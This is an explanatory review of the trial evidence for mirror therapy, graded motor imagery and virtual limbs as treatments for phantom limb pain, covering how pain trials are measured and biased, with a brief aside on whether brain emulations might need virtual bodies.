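# Mirror therapy, graded motor imagery and virtual limbs for phantom pain: the evidence, and what it implies for brain emulations

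## Phantom limb pain, its three treatments and how a pain trial is judged

Phantom limb pain is pain felt in a limb that is no longer there. Someone whose leg was amputated below the knee, for example, may still feel cramps in the missing toes months later. People describe the pain as stabbing, shooting, burning or throbbing, and some compare it to electric shocks. One person who lost an arm and a leg after a motorcycle accident described it "as if the skin of my arm has been ripped off". *Making sense of phantom limb pain* (Schone, Baker and colleagues, 2022) cites this case to show how much the experience varies.

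Drugs, nerve surgery and electrical stimulation have had limited success against phantom limb pain. Three other treatments work on the brain's sense of the missing limb, using a mirror, a staged course of imagined movement, or a virtual limb on a screen or in a headset. In all three, the patient at some point sees a limb where the missing one should be, or rehearses moving it, and many patients report less pain afterwards. Researchers disagree about why, and the cause may be the sight of the limb, the effort of trying to move it, weeks of practice, or the expectation of getting better.

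### Phantom pain, stump pain and phantom sensation

Two other experiences often accompany phantom limb pain. Stump pain, also called residual limb pain, comes from the part of the limb that remains. Its causes are mostly local. *Effective Interventions in Restoring Mobility and Relieving Pain After Lower Limb Amputation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists nerve injury, neuromas (tangles of regrown nerve at the cut end), poor blood supply, infection and pressure from the prosthesis. Phantom sensation is any non-painful feeling in the missing limb, such as a sense of its position, touch, itching or movement. About 80% of amputees have it.

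These categories are hard to separate in practice. Two people may report the same itch in a missing foot, and only one of them will call it painful. Stump pain and phantom pain also tend to occur in the same people. In one survey that Schone and colleagues cite, 33% of amputees named stump pain as their worst pain and 24% named phantom pain. The distinction matters because nobody expects mirror therapy to heal an infected stump. If patients in a trial rate only how much "the limb" hurts, their scores will combine a pain the treatment might relieve with one it probably cannot.

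### How common it is and how long it lasts

Somewhat more than half of amputees report phantom limb pain, though the figure depends heavily on how researchers ask. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people with amputations* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 data sets covering 12,738 people and estimated a prevalence of 64%, with individual studies ranging from 27% to 85.6%. The pooled estimate was 67% in developed countries and 54% in developing ones, and nobody has a firm explanation for the gap. *Prevalence of postamputation pain and its subtypes* (Schwingler, Moman and colleagues, 2021) found phantom pain in 53% and stump pain in 32% of people who had lost a leg to disease rather than injury.

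Much of the spread comes from whether studies ask people if they have phantom pain now or if they have ever had it. Stankevicius, Wallwork and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence and incidence of phantom limb pain, phantom limb sensations and telescoping*, found estimates of 6.7% to 88.1% for current pain and 76% to 87% for pain at any time. The lowest counts can come from studies that use medical records instead of asking patients. At one Japanese hospital, staff had noted phantom pain in the records of 31 of 298 patients during their stay, according to *Incidence of Clinically Documented Phantom Limb Pain During Hospitalization and Preoperative Risk Factors* (2026). Severity varies as widely. In one survey, 42% of amputees had no phantom pain, 9% had mild pain, 32% moderate and 17% severe, so roughly five in six of those with pain had moderate or severe pain.

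The pain usually starts within a week of the operation, but researchers disagree about whether it then eases. Aternali and Katz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding and managing phantom limb pain*, write that it generally does in most people. Three years later, Schone and colleagues, a group that includes Katz, reached the opposite view. They point out that the evidence for easing comes largely from people's recall of old pain, which is poor, and from surveys that people who no longer hurt have little reason to answer. Studies that follow the same patients from the operation onward show the share in pain and its average intensity holding roughly level for two years or more. The later argument is stronger because it rests on measurements taken at the time. If pain in the average patient does stay level, natural recovery cannot explain much of the improvement that a treatment trial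 records in people who lost a limb years ago. Individual patients' pain still rises and falls around their own average, which causes a different problem, discussed below.

### The weak record of drugs

Drugs remain the first treatment that most patients receive. The evidence for them is poor. Cochrane's *Drugs to treat phantom limb pain in people with missing limbs* (2016), from an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covers 14 trials with 269 participants in all. Morphine, gabapentin (an epilepsy drug) and ketamine (an anaesthetic) gave short-term relief compared with placebo. Memantine and the antidepressant amitriptyline did not appear to help. Ketamine's side effects included hallucinations and loss of consciousness. For gabapentin the reviewers could combine two trials, which gave an average advantage over placebo of 1.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval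 from 0.38 to 1.94. (The interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, and a wide one means that the trials were too small to say much.)

Even that modest result now looks less certain. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation* (Leal, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) is a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments with one another through a shared comparator such as placebo. Amitriptyline, gabapentin, memantine and morphine did not differ significantly from placebo, and gabapentin ranked last. Each drug had so few trials that it could still have a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have been detected by now.

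This record explains much of the interest in mirrors and headsets, which are also cheap or at least free of drug side effects. It does not mean that the alternatives have better evidence. When two researchers asked 27 specialists in 16 countries about 37 treatments, a majority judged seven effective, six of which were not drugs. But only about a quarter of the specialists agreed that strong scientific evidence supported any of the seven.

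### What the patient does in each treatment

In mirror therapy, the patient sits with an upright mirror along the midline of the body and the stump hidden behind it. The patient moves the intact hand or foot while watching its reflection, which appears where the missing limb would be, and usually tries to move the phantom in step.

In graded motor imagery, the patient first judges whether pictured hands or feet are left or right, then spends a period imagining movements of the missing limb, and only then begins mirror therapy. Therapists developed the treatment for complex regional pain syndrome, a chronic pain condition of an intact limb, and later used it for amputees.

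In virtual limb treatment, the patient wears a headset or faces a screen, sees a computer-drawn arm or leg in place of the missing one, and uses it to reach, grasp or play a game. In some systems, the intact limb controls the virtual one. In others, electrodes on the stump detect muscle activity as the patient tries to move the phantom limb. These systems are called extended reality, a term that covers virtual reality, where the whole scene is synthetic, and augmented reality, where the computer adds a limb to a live view of the patient.

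Trials of mirror therapy and graded motor imagery have used quite different doses. *The Efficacy of Graded Motor Imagery and Its Components on Phantom Limb Pain* (Limakatso, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) covers 11 randomised trials with 373 participants. Sessions lasted 10 to 30 minutes and took place one to seven times a week, over a period of one day to six weeks.

### Putting a number on pain

No blood test measures pain, so every trial depends on what patients report. Three measures are common. The 0–10 rating runs from no pain to the worst imaginable. On the 100 mm line, the patient marks a point between the same two extremes, and the researcher measures its distance from the no-pain end. When reviewers combine trials, they multiply 0–10 ratings by ten to put them roughly on the line's scale. The Pain Rating Index comes from the short McGill questionnaire, in which the patient scores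 15 descriptions of pain, such as "throbbing" or "shooting", from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The index is the sum of these scores, from 0 to 45. A patient whose pain stays equally strong but stops burning and stabbing could improve on the index but not on the other two measures.

That choice of measures can lead to misleading results. Leal and colleagues counted 29 different instruments across the 17 reviews they examined. A team that collects six measures and reports only the best result will find "effects" by luck alone, so careful researchers name their main outcome in advance.

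A change also has to be large enough to matter to the patient. Pain researchers commonly treat a fall of 2 points on the 0–10 rating, or of 30%, as meaningful, and a fall of 50% as substantial. A fall from 8 to 6 meets the 2-point threshold but is only 25%, while a fall from 3 to 2 exceeds 30% but is only 1 point. These thresholds apply to change in one person. For the average difference between two groups of patients, the 2023 review by Limakatso and colleagues used a threshold of 10 mm on the 100 mm line and required the whole confidence interval to exceed it.

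### Why untreated patients improve

People seek treatment and join trials when their pain is bad. Because pain fluctuates, a bad spell tends to be followed by more ordinary pain, with or without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a made-up example shows how much improvement it can produce.

Suppose 90 amputees each have pain that averages 5 out of 10 over the long run. In any given week, a third of them rate it 3, a third 5 and a third 7, and each person's rating is unrelated to their rating six weeks later. A trial admits only people who rate their pain 7 or above at enrolment. Thirty qualify, and they receive no treatment.

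| | Rating 3 | Rating 5 | Rating 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 people, in any week | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| The 30 who enrol, on entry | 0 | 0 | 30 | 7 |
| The same 30, six weeks later | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The average has dropped by 2 points. Twenty of the 30 patients have had a "meaningful" reduction by the 2-point rule, and ten have had their pain fall by more than half. If they had done mirror therapy during those six weeks, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the therapy. Real patients differ in their long-run averages, and their pain this week partly predicts their pain next month, so this kind of drop is usually smaller in practice than in the example, though it seldom disappears.

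Now suppose that the trial splits such people at random into two groups, and that the treatment takes 1 point off everyone's pain. The treated group's pain falls from 7 to 4 and the untreated group's from 7 to 5. The within-group change for the treated group is 3 points, but the effect of the treatment is the between-group difference, which is 1 point. Reports of pain trials often stress the larger, within-group figure, and some conclude that a treatment works because the treated group improved "significantly" and the control group did not. That inference is wrong because one group's change can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two changes hardly differ.

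Reviewers often convert the between-group difference into a standardised effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. In the example the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so the 1-point effect becomes 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The conversion lets reviewers combine trials that used different scales. However, the same 1-point relief gives a larger effect size in a trial where patients' scores vary less, so it is worth checking the difference in points too.

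### Controls and blinding

The meaning of a between-group difference depends on the control group. Comparing a therapy with no treatment or routine care accounts for regression to the mean and natural recovery, but not for the effects of a therapist's attention, a new and interesting routine, or hope. A sham control is meant to account for these too, by giving patients everything except the part that supposedly works. For mirror therapy, the usual sham is the same exercises with the mirror covered. An active control is another treatment, and a finding of no difference is hard to interpret because both treatments may have worked or neither.

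Schone and colleagues warn that patients given a covered mirror as a sham may get bored, so that the two groups differ in engagement as well as in what they see. They suggest that the sham group instead watch the reflection while moving the phantom out of step with it.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. In a drug trial, an identical capsule can blind the patient, the clinician who treats the patient and the assessor who records the outcome. Blinding is much harder in trials of treatments such as mirror therapy. The therapist knows whether a cloth covers the mirror, and a patient who has read about mirror therapy can guess what the cloth means. In the 11 trials that Limakatso and colleagues assessed, neither the patients nor the therapists were blind to the treatment. Only three trials were rated at low risk of bias for blinding the assessor. Even that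 protects less than it seems to, because the assessor in a pain trial mostly records a number that the patient supplies, which already reflects any expectation of improvement.

Reviewers sum up such worries with GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results between trials, imprecision (usually too few patients), patients or treatments that do not match the question, and signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished. The rating reflects confidence in an estimate, not the size of the effect, so a large effect can have very low certainty, as with graded motor imagery, whose pooled result comes from 30 people. Mirror therapy has the same rating, though its evidence comes from more patients.

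### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its workings. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes the approach as an attempt to achieve software intelligence by copying the function of biological nervous systems. After an amputation, the brain can still send commands to the missing hand, but it no longer receives signals about touch or position from it. An emulation of the brain alone would lack the entire body, with no muscles to move and no signals from skin, joints or gut. If phantom pain comes from that kind of loss, an emulation might suffer something like it. An obvious remedy to try would be a virtual body that takes the emulation's motor commands and returns sensory signals, much as a headset gives an amputee a virtual arm. The comparison is imperfect, partly because an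 amputee keeps a stump full of cut nerves, which an emulation would lack unless somebody modelled them.

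## The view that seeing the missing limb relieves the pain

The oldest explanation of mirror therapy is that seeing the reflection relieves the pain. The patient sees a healthy limb move as intended where the phantom hurts, which is supposed to correct a fault in the brain's control of the missing limb. *inMotion* (2010), a magazine for amputees, described this as "tricking the brain" out of pain. Some anecdotes fit this explanation well. In *The Mirror Cure for Phantom Pain*, the pain researcher Lorimer Moseley describes a driver who had lost a leg at the age of six. To treat the pain in his missing foot, he put his prosthetic leg where he felt the missing one to be and pushed a screwdriver into the sore spot. This stopped the pain, provided he could see the screwdriver go in.

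### The mirror box and the clenched hand

The modern treatment began with a cardboard box described in *Synaesthesia in Phantom Limbs Induced with Mirrors* (Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran, 1996). The box had no top or front, and a mirror stood upright in the middle. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran tried it on ten people who had lost an arm. Each patient put the intact hand on one side of the mirror and the phantom on the other, then shifted the real hand until its reflection lay where the phantom seemed to be. The patient then moved both hands together, as if conducting an orchestra.

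Many amputees cannot move their phantom. Five of the ten patients also had painful spasms in which the phantom hand clenched. With their eyes closed, nearly all the patients felt the real hand move while the phantom stayed frozen. When they looked in the mirror, six of the ten felt the phantom move too, and four of the five with spasms could open the phantom hand and end the spasm.

One of the four was a 55-year-old engineer who had lost his left arm to cancer seven months earlier. During a spasm he felt his nails digging into his palm, and he needed half an hour or more to open the phantom hand by effort alone. On four occasions he tried for five minutes with his eyes closed and could not open it. When he then looked into the box and opened both hands, the spasm stopped for several hours.

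The researchers first gave a 56-year-old man a placebo, an electrical nerve stimulator for his intact arm. They told him that it would restore movement to the phantom and relieve the spasms, as it had for other patients. He used it five times and complained that it was useless. The mirror then worked all six times he tried it at home. This is a good test for a single patient, but the mirror produced a startling illusion while the stimulator only made his arm tingle, so the mirror may have raised his hopes more.

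The most dramatic result came from a man whose phantom arm had been immobile for about ten years. He practised with the box at home for 15 minutes a day. After three weeks he reported that the phantom arm had disappeared, except for the fingers and part of the palm, which dangled from the stump near his shoulder. The pain in his phantom elbow disappeared when the elbow did, and it had not returned six months later.

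Moving the intact hand also sends signals to the brain, so the researchers had two patients keep still while a researcher's hand supplied the reflection. Both patients vividly felt the phantom move. When the thumb in the mirror seemed to bend backwards, one of them winced and described a painful tug. This is the paper's best evidence that sight alone can change what an amputee feels, but it doesn't show that sight relieves pain. The man who winced could move his phantom with the mirror's help, but even prolonged use of the box did not relieve his constant pain. Another man spent nearly half an hour trying to open his clenched phantom hand. He could see it move but felt no movement.

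Four people with both arms intact also tried the box and felt no movement in the hidden hand. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran suggest that vision has more influence in amputees because no signals from a real arm contradict it. They were cautious about pain relief, writing that the procedure "certainly should not be regarded as a 'treatment'" until someone ran blinded trials.

### From a missing signal to pain

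The box came out of a theory called learned paralysis. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran had noticed that when a nerve injury paralysed an arm before its amputation, the phantom tended to be paralysed too, often in the same position. They proposed that the brain had learned the paralysis and could perhaps unlearn it. With the later additions of other researchers, the chain runs as follows:

1. The motor cortex sends a command to move the missing hand. The parietal lobes, which keep track of the body's position, monitor the command.
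2. No signal comes back from muscles, joints or eyes to confirm that the hand has moved. If the arm was already paralysed before the amputation, the patient has also spent months watching it fail to move.
3. After enough failures the brain treats the hand as fixed, and the patient can no longer move the phantom.
4. The patient feels the conflict between command and feedback as pain.
5. The reflection supplies the missing confirmation. The hand appears to open on command, the conflict shrinks and the pain eases.

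The fourth step is the weakest. In 1996 it applied only to the clenched hand. The authors suggested, as one possibility, that feedback from a real hand normally damps the command to clench, so without a hand the command grows stronger, and the patient may feel the excess effort as pain. Later researchers widened this idea into a general theory of phantom pain, now usually called sensorimotor mismatch. For example, *Mirror Therapy for Phantom Limb Pain* (Chan, Heilman and colleagues, 2007) proposed that a conflict between what patients see and where they feel the limb to be may induce the pain.

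The two versions make different predictions. If the pain comes from a locked, clenching hand, the mirror should relieve cramps but not other pains. This matches the case of one woman in the 1996 study, for whom the mirror ended the tightness in her fingers but not the burning. The study argued that her case ruled out a placebo effect. It doesn't, because a patient who watches her hand open has good reason to expect the tightness to ease but little reason to expect the same of the burning.

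The narrow version fits data from larger samples less well. In *Trajectory of Phantom Limb Pain Relief using Mirror Therapy*, Griffin, Curran and colleagues pooled two groups of leg amputees who had used a mirror and analysed each description of pain separately. Cramping declined during treatment, but so did throbbing, shooting and stabbing pain, which have no obvious connection with paralysis. Burning again showed no significant change. They concluded that the theory of learned paralysis needs revising or replacing, and suggested that the mirror may instead overwrite old memories of the limb's position. *A Survey of Frozen Phantom Limb Experiences* also notes that some amputees have a frozen phantom that does not hurt, so paralysis alone cannot be enough to cause pain.

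Moseley raises two further problems for the mismatch theory. Closing the eyes should help, because the patient no longer sees that the limb is absent, yet in the trial by Chan and colleagues, most patients who imagined movements with their eyes closed got worse. And if conflict causes the pain, resolving it should bring relief at once, but the trials with results in favour of the mirror involved weeks of practice. A defender could answer that one look in the mirror can stop a spasm, but undoing a habit learned over years takes repetition. The 1996 cases include examples of both. However, this answer makes practice part of the explanation, so seeing the limb is no longer sufficient by itself.

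Some supporters appeal instead to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person makes a movement and when the person watches someone else make it. Moseley doubts this too, because these cells should also fire when a patient moves behind a covered mirror, and most patients who did that did not improve.

### The trials that its defenders cite

Chan and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a full course of mirror therapy. They assigned 22 people who had lost a foot or leg to one of three groups. The first group moved both the real and the phantom foot while watching the real foot's reflection in a mirror. The second did the same with a sheet over the mirror, and the third closed their eyes and imagined moving the phantom foot. Everyone was to practise for 15 minutes a day for four weeks. Eighteen people finished, six in each group.

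All six mirror patients improved, and their median pain fell from about 30 to about 5 on a 100-point scale. With the covered mirror, one patient improved and three got worse. In the imagery group, two improved and four got worse, according to Hitti's news report from the time, *Phantom Limb Pain*. *Is mirror therapy all it is cracked up to be?* (Moseley, Gallace and Spence, 2008) reports no improvement in the imagery group, but this discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between the two mirrors.

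Chance is unlikely to explain that result. Seven of the 12 people in the two mirror groups improved, and six of those seven were in the uncovered group. If the reflection made no difference, a random split would produce that division less than 1% of the time.

Bias is harder to rule out. Moseley asked which groups the dropouts came from, what period the pain ratings covered and how the researchers had guarded against patients reporting what was expected of them. If all four dropouts were mirror patients who had not improved, the success rate would fall from six in six to six in ten. The Physiotherapy Evidence Database gives the trial by Chan and colleagues 3 out of 10 for design. The trial gets no credit for blinding, similar groups at the start or adequate follow-up, although it was published as a letter to a journal, which leaves little room for such details.

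The result is also harder to interpret because some control patients got worse. Supporters can say that trying to move a phantom limb without seeing it respond aggravates the conflict. If so, harm from the control exercises explains part of the mirror's advantage, which would be smaller in a comparison with no treatment.

The evidence for lasting relief comes from Griffin and colleagues, who describe the same patients up to four months after treatment. Among those whose pain had fallen after a month with the mirror, all but two said it had gone. The other two relapsed after two months, repeated the four-week course and recovered. However, the trial had allowed control patients to switch to the mirror, which left no untreated group for comparison. Also, 17 of the 21 patients had lost the limb within the previous five months.

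Finn, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Mirror Therapy for Upper Extremity Phantom Limb*, repeated the design with 15 men who had lost an arm. Nine used the mirror, and the other six formed the control group, three with a covered mirror and three with imagery. Over 20 sessions the mirror group's average pain fell from 41.4 mm (44.1 in the abstract) to 27.5 mm on the 100 mm line, and eight of the nine men improved. Their time in pain fell from about 17 hours a day to seven and a half. The control group's pain rose from 35.2 to 48.5 mm.

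The two changes differ by 27 mm, which would be a very large effect, but almost half of that difference comes from the controls getting worse. All six controls stopped their exercises after 11 sessions because they had no relief or more pain, so the trial has no randomised comparison at four weeks. The researchers compared each group with its own starting point instead of with the other group. They also mistakenly based the trial's planned size on a 60% "response rate" from the 1996 study, which was the share of patients who felt the phantom move, not the share whose pain eased.

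Five of the six controls then completed a mirror course, and all five improved. Finn and colleagues take this as support for the view that seeing the missing limb relieves the pain. However, these men had just left a treatment that was not working, and they knew they were moving to the one the researchers hoped would succeed. With so few patients, the trial makes it plausible that a supervised course helps recent arm amputees, but it cannot show that the reflection is the reason.

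Natural recovery is a much less likely explanation for the relief that Ol, van Heng and colleagues (2018) reported in *Mirror therapy for phantom limb and stump pain*. They treated 45 landmine survivors in Cambodia an average of 23 years after amputation. Fifteen used a mirror for five minutes every morning and evening. For another 15, a relative touched the stump with objects such as a stone and a feather while the patient did not look. The last 15 did both. After four weeks, phantom pain on a 10-point scale had fallen by 5.0 points with the mirror, 4.3 with touch and 6.2 with both, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The relief was still there three months later.

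Falls in pain of that size after two decades are impressive, but they aren't evidence that seeing the limb helps, since patients who never saw a reflection did about as well. In the mirror group, stump pain also fell, by 6.2 points, which was more than the fall in phantom pain. The mismatch theory gives no reason for a mirror to relieve stump pain. The patients had heard an explanation of how sensory stimulation might change the brain, and families and local health workers joined in the treatment. Without a covered-mirror or untreated group, nobody can separate the effects of the explanation and the support from those of the exercises. The trial scores 2 out of 10 in the database.

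The most recent of the four trials, *Effectiveness of mirror therapy on management of phantom limb pain and adjustment* (Noureen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), has the best score, 6. It studied people who use a prosthesis. The assessors did not know who had received which treatment, the groups were comparable at the start, and follow-up was adequate. But the researchers did not conceal the allocation, so the people enrolling patients could in principle foresee which group the next patient would join. The patients also knew their treatment, so a difference between the groups could come from expectation.

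Even so, Barbin, Seetha and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of mirror therapy on pain and motor control of phantom limb*, found that 17 of 18 studies reported a benefit for pain. They declined to recommend mirror therapy as a first treatment because most of the evidence was weak.

### A course of treatment, and how much practice varies

A common course is 15 minutes a day for four weeks. In a study by Griffin and colleagues, patients with a missing foot pressed an imaginary accelerator, swung the foot like a windscreen wiper and drew circles with the toes, spending five minutes on each exercise. They began slowly so the phantom could keep pace, and made the movements wider as it loosened.

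Griffin and colleagues judged the treatment effective in 27 of 31 people. Of those 27, people who started with mild pain had clear relief by the seventh session, those with moderate pain by the fourteenth, and those with severe pain by the twenty-first. These timings exclude the four people who did not respond, and some are based on only a few measurements, so they are only a rough guide to how long a patient should continue. In the trial by Finn and colleagues, the direction of change in pain by the tenth session matched the final result for all nine mirror patients.

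Results at home are more modest. Darnall and Li (2012), in *Home-Based Self-Delivered Mirror Therapy for Phantom Pain*, gave 40 amputees brief instructions and asked them to practise alone for 25 minutes a day. Nine never started, and 26 completed two months. Their median reduction in pain was about 15%, and nine of the 26 reached 30%, which researchers usually treat as meaningful. The study had no control group, so the effect of the mirror itself may be smaller. Griffin and colleagues also mention an unpublished survey of more than 200 amputees, in which a third had tried a mirror and only 40% of those reported a benefit.

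Limakatso, McGowan and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Evaluating Mirror Therapy Protocols in Phantom Limb Pain Clinical Trials*, looked for differences in method that might explain why results vary so much. They found 32 studies, and in 21 of them pain fell by at least half or by 2 points out of 10. Most features of method were about as common in the unsuccessful studies as in the successful ones.

| Feature of the treatment | 21 studies with meaningful relief | 11 studies without |
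|---|---|---|
| Patients moved the phantom in time with the intact limb | 12 (57%) | 7 (64%) |
| Patients did not move the phantom | 6 (29%) | 3 (27%) |
| Daily sessions | 11 (52%) | 7 (64%) |
| Four-week course | 10 (48%) | 7 (64%) |
| Treatment only in a clinic | 15 (71%) | 3 (27%) |

The only large difference in the table is between treatment in a clinic and practice at home. The review suggests that people practising at home may skip sessions. A therapist's attention could also produce this pattern, and so could selective reporting. Eight of the 15 successful clinic studies were case studies, which clinicians are more likely to write up when a patient recovers. Across the whole review, nine of the 11 case studies reached the threshold for relief, compared with eight of the 14 randomised trials. The threshold also measures only how far the treated patients' pain fell, without comparing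 it with a control group.

The six successful studies in which patients kept the phantom still mildly support the view that seeing the limb relieves the pain, because those patients improved while mainly watching. Limakatso and colleagues suspect that trying to move the phantom matters more than seeing it, and they point out that pooled trials show no significant advantage for mirror therapy over a covered mirror. They were surprised, however, that phantom movement did not distinguish the successful studies from the others. One possible reason is that researchers cannot see whether a patient is moving a phantom, so some patients in the "moving" studies may not have done so.

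### Harms

Mirror therapy can distress people or make their pain worse. In the trial by Chan and colleagues, two of the six patients who used a mirror briefly felt grief when they saw the reflected limb. Among the people Darnall and Li followed at home, two reported more phantom pain, two became more aware of the missing limb and one felt depressed at the sight of the leg in the mirror. Two others got cramp in the intact limb, but it stopped when they moved more gently. In 2009, Casale and colleagues reported dizziness and confusion in leg amputees during mirror therapy.

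Some of this may depend on the dose. Limakatso and colleagues warn that too much practice can bring on pain, fatigue, stiffness or spasms in the phantom, and they advise starting with simple movements in a comfortable range. Griffin and colleagues found no significant rise in average pain over the first five sessions, although some of their patients had complained of more pain. An average can hide a few people who get worse. Nobody has a reliable rate for any of these harms, partly because researchers often fail to report them. Leal and colleagues list a 2022 review of ten mirror therapy trials, with 450 participants, that gives no information on adverse effects.

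## The view that the brain must be retrained in stages: graded motor imagery

Graded motor imagery was developed in response to a failure of mirror therapy. McCabe's group had found that mirror therapy relieved recent cases of complex regional pain syndrome but not long-standing ones, and some patients with long-standing cases reportedly found the exercises intolerably painful. Moseley (2004), in *Graded motor imagery is effective for long-standing complex regional pain syndrome*, suspected that the brain's command to move a limb can be enough to cause pain. If so, mirror therapy starts patients on one of the hardest tasks. Moseley therefore designed a course that engages the brain's movement networks only lightly at first and introduces the mirror in the fifth week.

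### Why the course starts with pictures

The most direct evidence that a motor command can hurt comes from people who only imagined moving. Moseley's *Imagined movements cause pain and swelling in a patient* describes someone with complex regional pain syndrome whose pain and swelling increased during imagined movements, although the muscles stayed inactive. In *Thinking about movement hurts*, Moseley, Zalucki and colleagues (2008) gave a similar task to 37 people with chronic arm pain, checked for muscle activity, and found that imagining movement hurt. All these people still had the painful limb, and the evidence from amputees is weaker. In the trial by Chan and colleagues, most of the patients who imagined moving the phantom got worse, but so did half of those with a covered mirror, so the imagining may not have been the cause.

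The order of the stages follows from what each task does in the brain. Judging whether a pictured hand is left or right activates the premotor cortex, which plans movements, but not the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Imagining a movement activates both. Mirror therapy adds real movement and the sight of it. *Reflections, imagery, and illusions* (Moseley, 2009) describes the course as very gradual exposure of the brain to movement, modelled on physical rehabilitation. *The Effectiveness of Graded Motor Imagery for Reducing Phantom Limb Pain* (Limakatso, 2018) compares the three stages to standing, walking and running.

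The stages are less distinct in practice. Rierola-Fochs, Merchán-Baeza and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of graded motor imagery protocol in phantom limb pain*, note that beginners may judge a picture by consciously imagining the movement. That activates the primary motor cortex after all and can raise their pain until the judgement becomes automatic.

Moseley expected the course to help amputees because researchers had reported a change, in both conditions, in the brain area that represents the painful limb. Others have since disputed this finding in amputees.

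### What the patient does at each stage

In the first stage, the patient looks at photographs of hands or feet in various postures and says as quickly as possible whether each is left or right. According to Limakatso, the patient makes a quick guess, mentally turns their own limb to match the picture, and then confirms or changes the guess. Accuracy is supposed to reflect how well the brain represents the limb. Moseley found that people with complex regional pain syndrome took longer to judge postures they would expect to hurt, which suggests that even this task involves planning a movement.

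In the second stage, the patient looks at a picture of the missing limb in an easy posture and imagines moving into that posture and back again. For this to be phantom motor imagery, the patient should imagine it from their own viewpoint and without tensing the stump. If this hurts, the 2022 protocol advises imagining the movement with the intact limb first, and if that also hurts, imagining it as if watching someone else.

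The third stage is mirror therapy, which therapists run in different ways. Limakatso's patients moved the phantom and the intact limb together. Under the 2022 protocol, patients were to attempt no movement on the amputated side at first, because the attempt might increase the conflict between command and feedback, and to bring in the stump later. They spent one week on simple joint movements, one on textures, temperatures and other sensations, and one on handling everyday objects.

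The amount of practice also varies widely. Rierola-Fochs, Terradas-Monllor and colleagues (2025), in *Graded Motor Imagery (GRAMI Protocol) for Phantom Limb Pain*, tested a home course called GraMI, in which a phone app provides the first two stages. The table compares its doses with those of the original course and Limakatso's trial.

| Stage | Moseley, 2004 | Limakatso | Rierola-Fochs and colleagues, 2025 |
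|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right judgement | 2 weeks, about 10 minutes every waking hour | 2 weeks, 10 minutes every waking hour | 3 weeks, 20 minutes twice a day, 5 days a week |
| Imagined movement | 2 weeks, about 15 minutes every waking hour | 2 weeks, 10 minutes every waking hour | 3 weeks, 20 minutes twice a day, 5 days a week |
| Mirror therapy | 2 weeks, a set of pictured postures every waking hour | 2 weeks, 10 minutes every waking hour | 3 weeks, 20 minutes once a day, 5 days a week |

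Limakatso's schedule takes two hours a day, or 84 hours if a patient misses nothing, while GraMI takes 25 hours. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues credit part of their result to the intensity of their course, but it involves less than a third as much practice as Limakatso's. GraMI's doses came from a panel rather than an experiment. In *Development and Validation of a Graded Motor Imagery Intervention*, Rierola-Fochs, Varela-Vásquez and colleagues (2021) asked 15 physiotherapists and occupational therapists to rate a draft course, then revised it and asked again until the ratings agreed. The panel had practice in the first two stages raised from once to twice a day. Such agreement makes a course easier to standardise, but it does not show that the chosen dose is better than another.

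### Whether the order matters

Moseley's first trial of the course compared it with ongoing care in 13 people who developed complex regional pain syndrome after a wrist fracture. Pain fell by about 20 points on a 100-point questionnaire, and the control patients improved by a similar amount when they later took the course. Pain and swelling had already fallen significantly in the early stages, before patients saw a moving hand reflected in the mirror. If phantom limb pain behaves the same way, seeing the limb move cannot be necessary for relief.

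Moseley suggested that the course might work by activating the premotor and motor networks in a helpful sequence, or by making patients pay attention to a limb they had learned to neglect, since they trained for about a sixth of their waking day. Shuffling the stages should disrupt the first effect but not the second. Moseley (2005), in *Is successful rehabilitation of complex regional pain syndrome due to sustained attention*, tested this, again in people with complex regional pain syndrome after a wrist fracture. According to Limakatso, the prescribed order worked better than a different one.

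This comparison is the best evidence for retraining in stages, because every patient did some form of the same exercises. No one has repeated it in amputees, whose pain may not respond to movement in the same way. In their 2023 review, Limakatso and colleagues found no trial of left/right judgement alone for phantom limb pain, and the two small trials of imagined movement alone showed no benefit.

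### The first two trials with amputees

*Graded motor imagery for pathologic pain* (Moseley, 2006) reports the first randomised trial of the course for phantom limb pain. The 51 patients received either six weeks of graded motor imagery or physiotherapy and ongoing medical care. Average pain fell by 23.4 mm on the 100 mm line with graded motor imagery and by 10.5 mm in the comparison group. The abstract reports that the patient's diagnosis made no significant difference to the result.

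We can learn little about amputees from that finding, because only nine of the 51 participants had phantom limb pain after an amputation. Most of the others had complex regional pain syndrome. Oldham (2012), in *In adult amputees does graded motor imagery reduce phantom limb pain?*, points out that the trial was too small to compare the diagnoses. Limakatso gives the average fall in pain after treatment as 3.2 points out of 10 for the five amputees who took the course and 0.6 for the four who did not. Six months later, the falls were 3.8 and 0.7 points. The amputees who took the course also gained more in everyday function at first, but the advantage was gone by six months. The Physiotherapy Evidence Database scores the trial 5 out of 10, with no credit for concealing the allocation or for having similar groups at the start.

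In *The effectiveness of graded motor imagery for reducing phantom limb pain* (2020), Limakatso, Madden and colleagues report the first of these trials in amputees only, run at three hospitals in Cape Town. They found 224 people with amputations in the records, could not reach 147, and enrolled 21 who had phantom limb pain and met the other criteria. All but one had lost a leg, mostly to diabetes. Eleven took the course and ten continued with routine physiotherapy. The trial has a score of 7 in the database.

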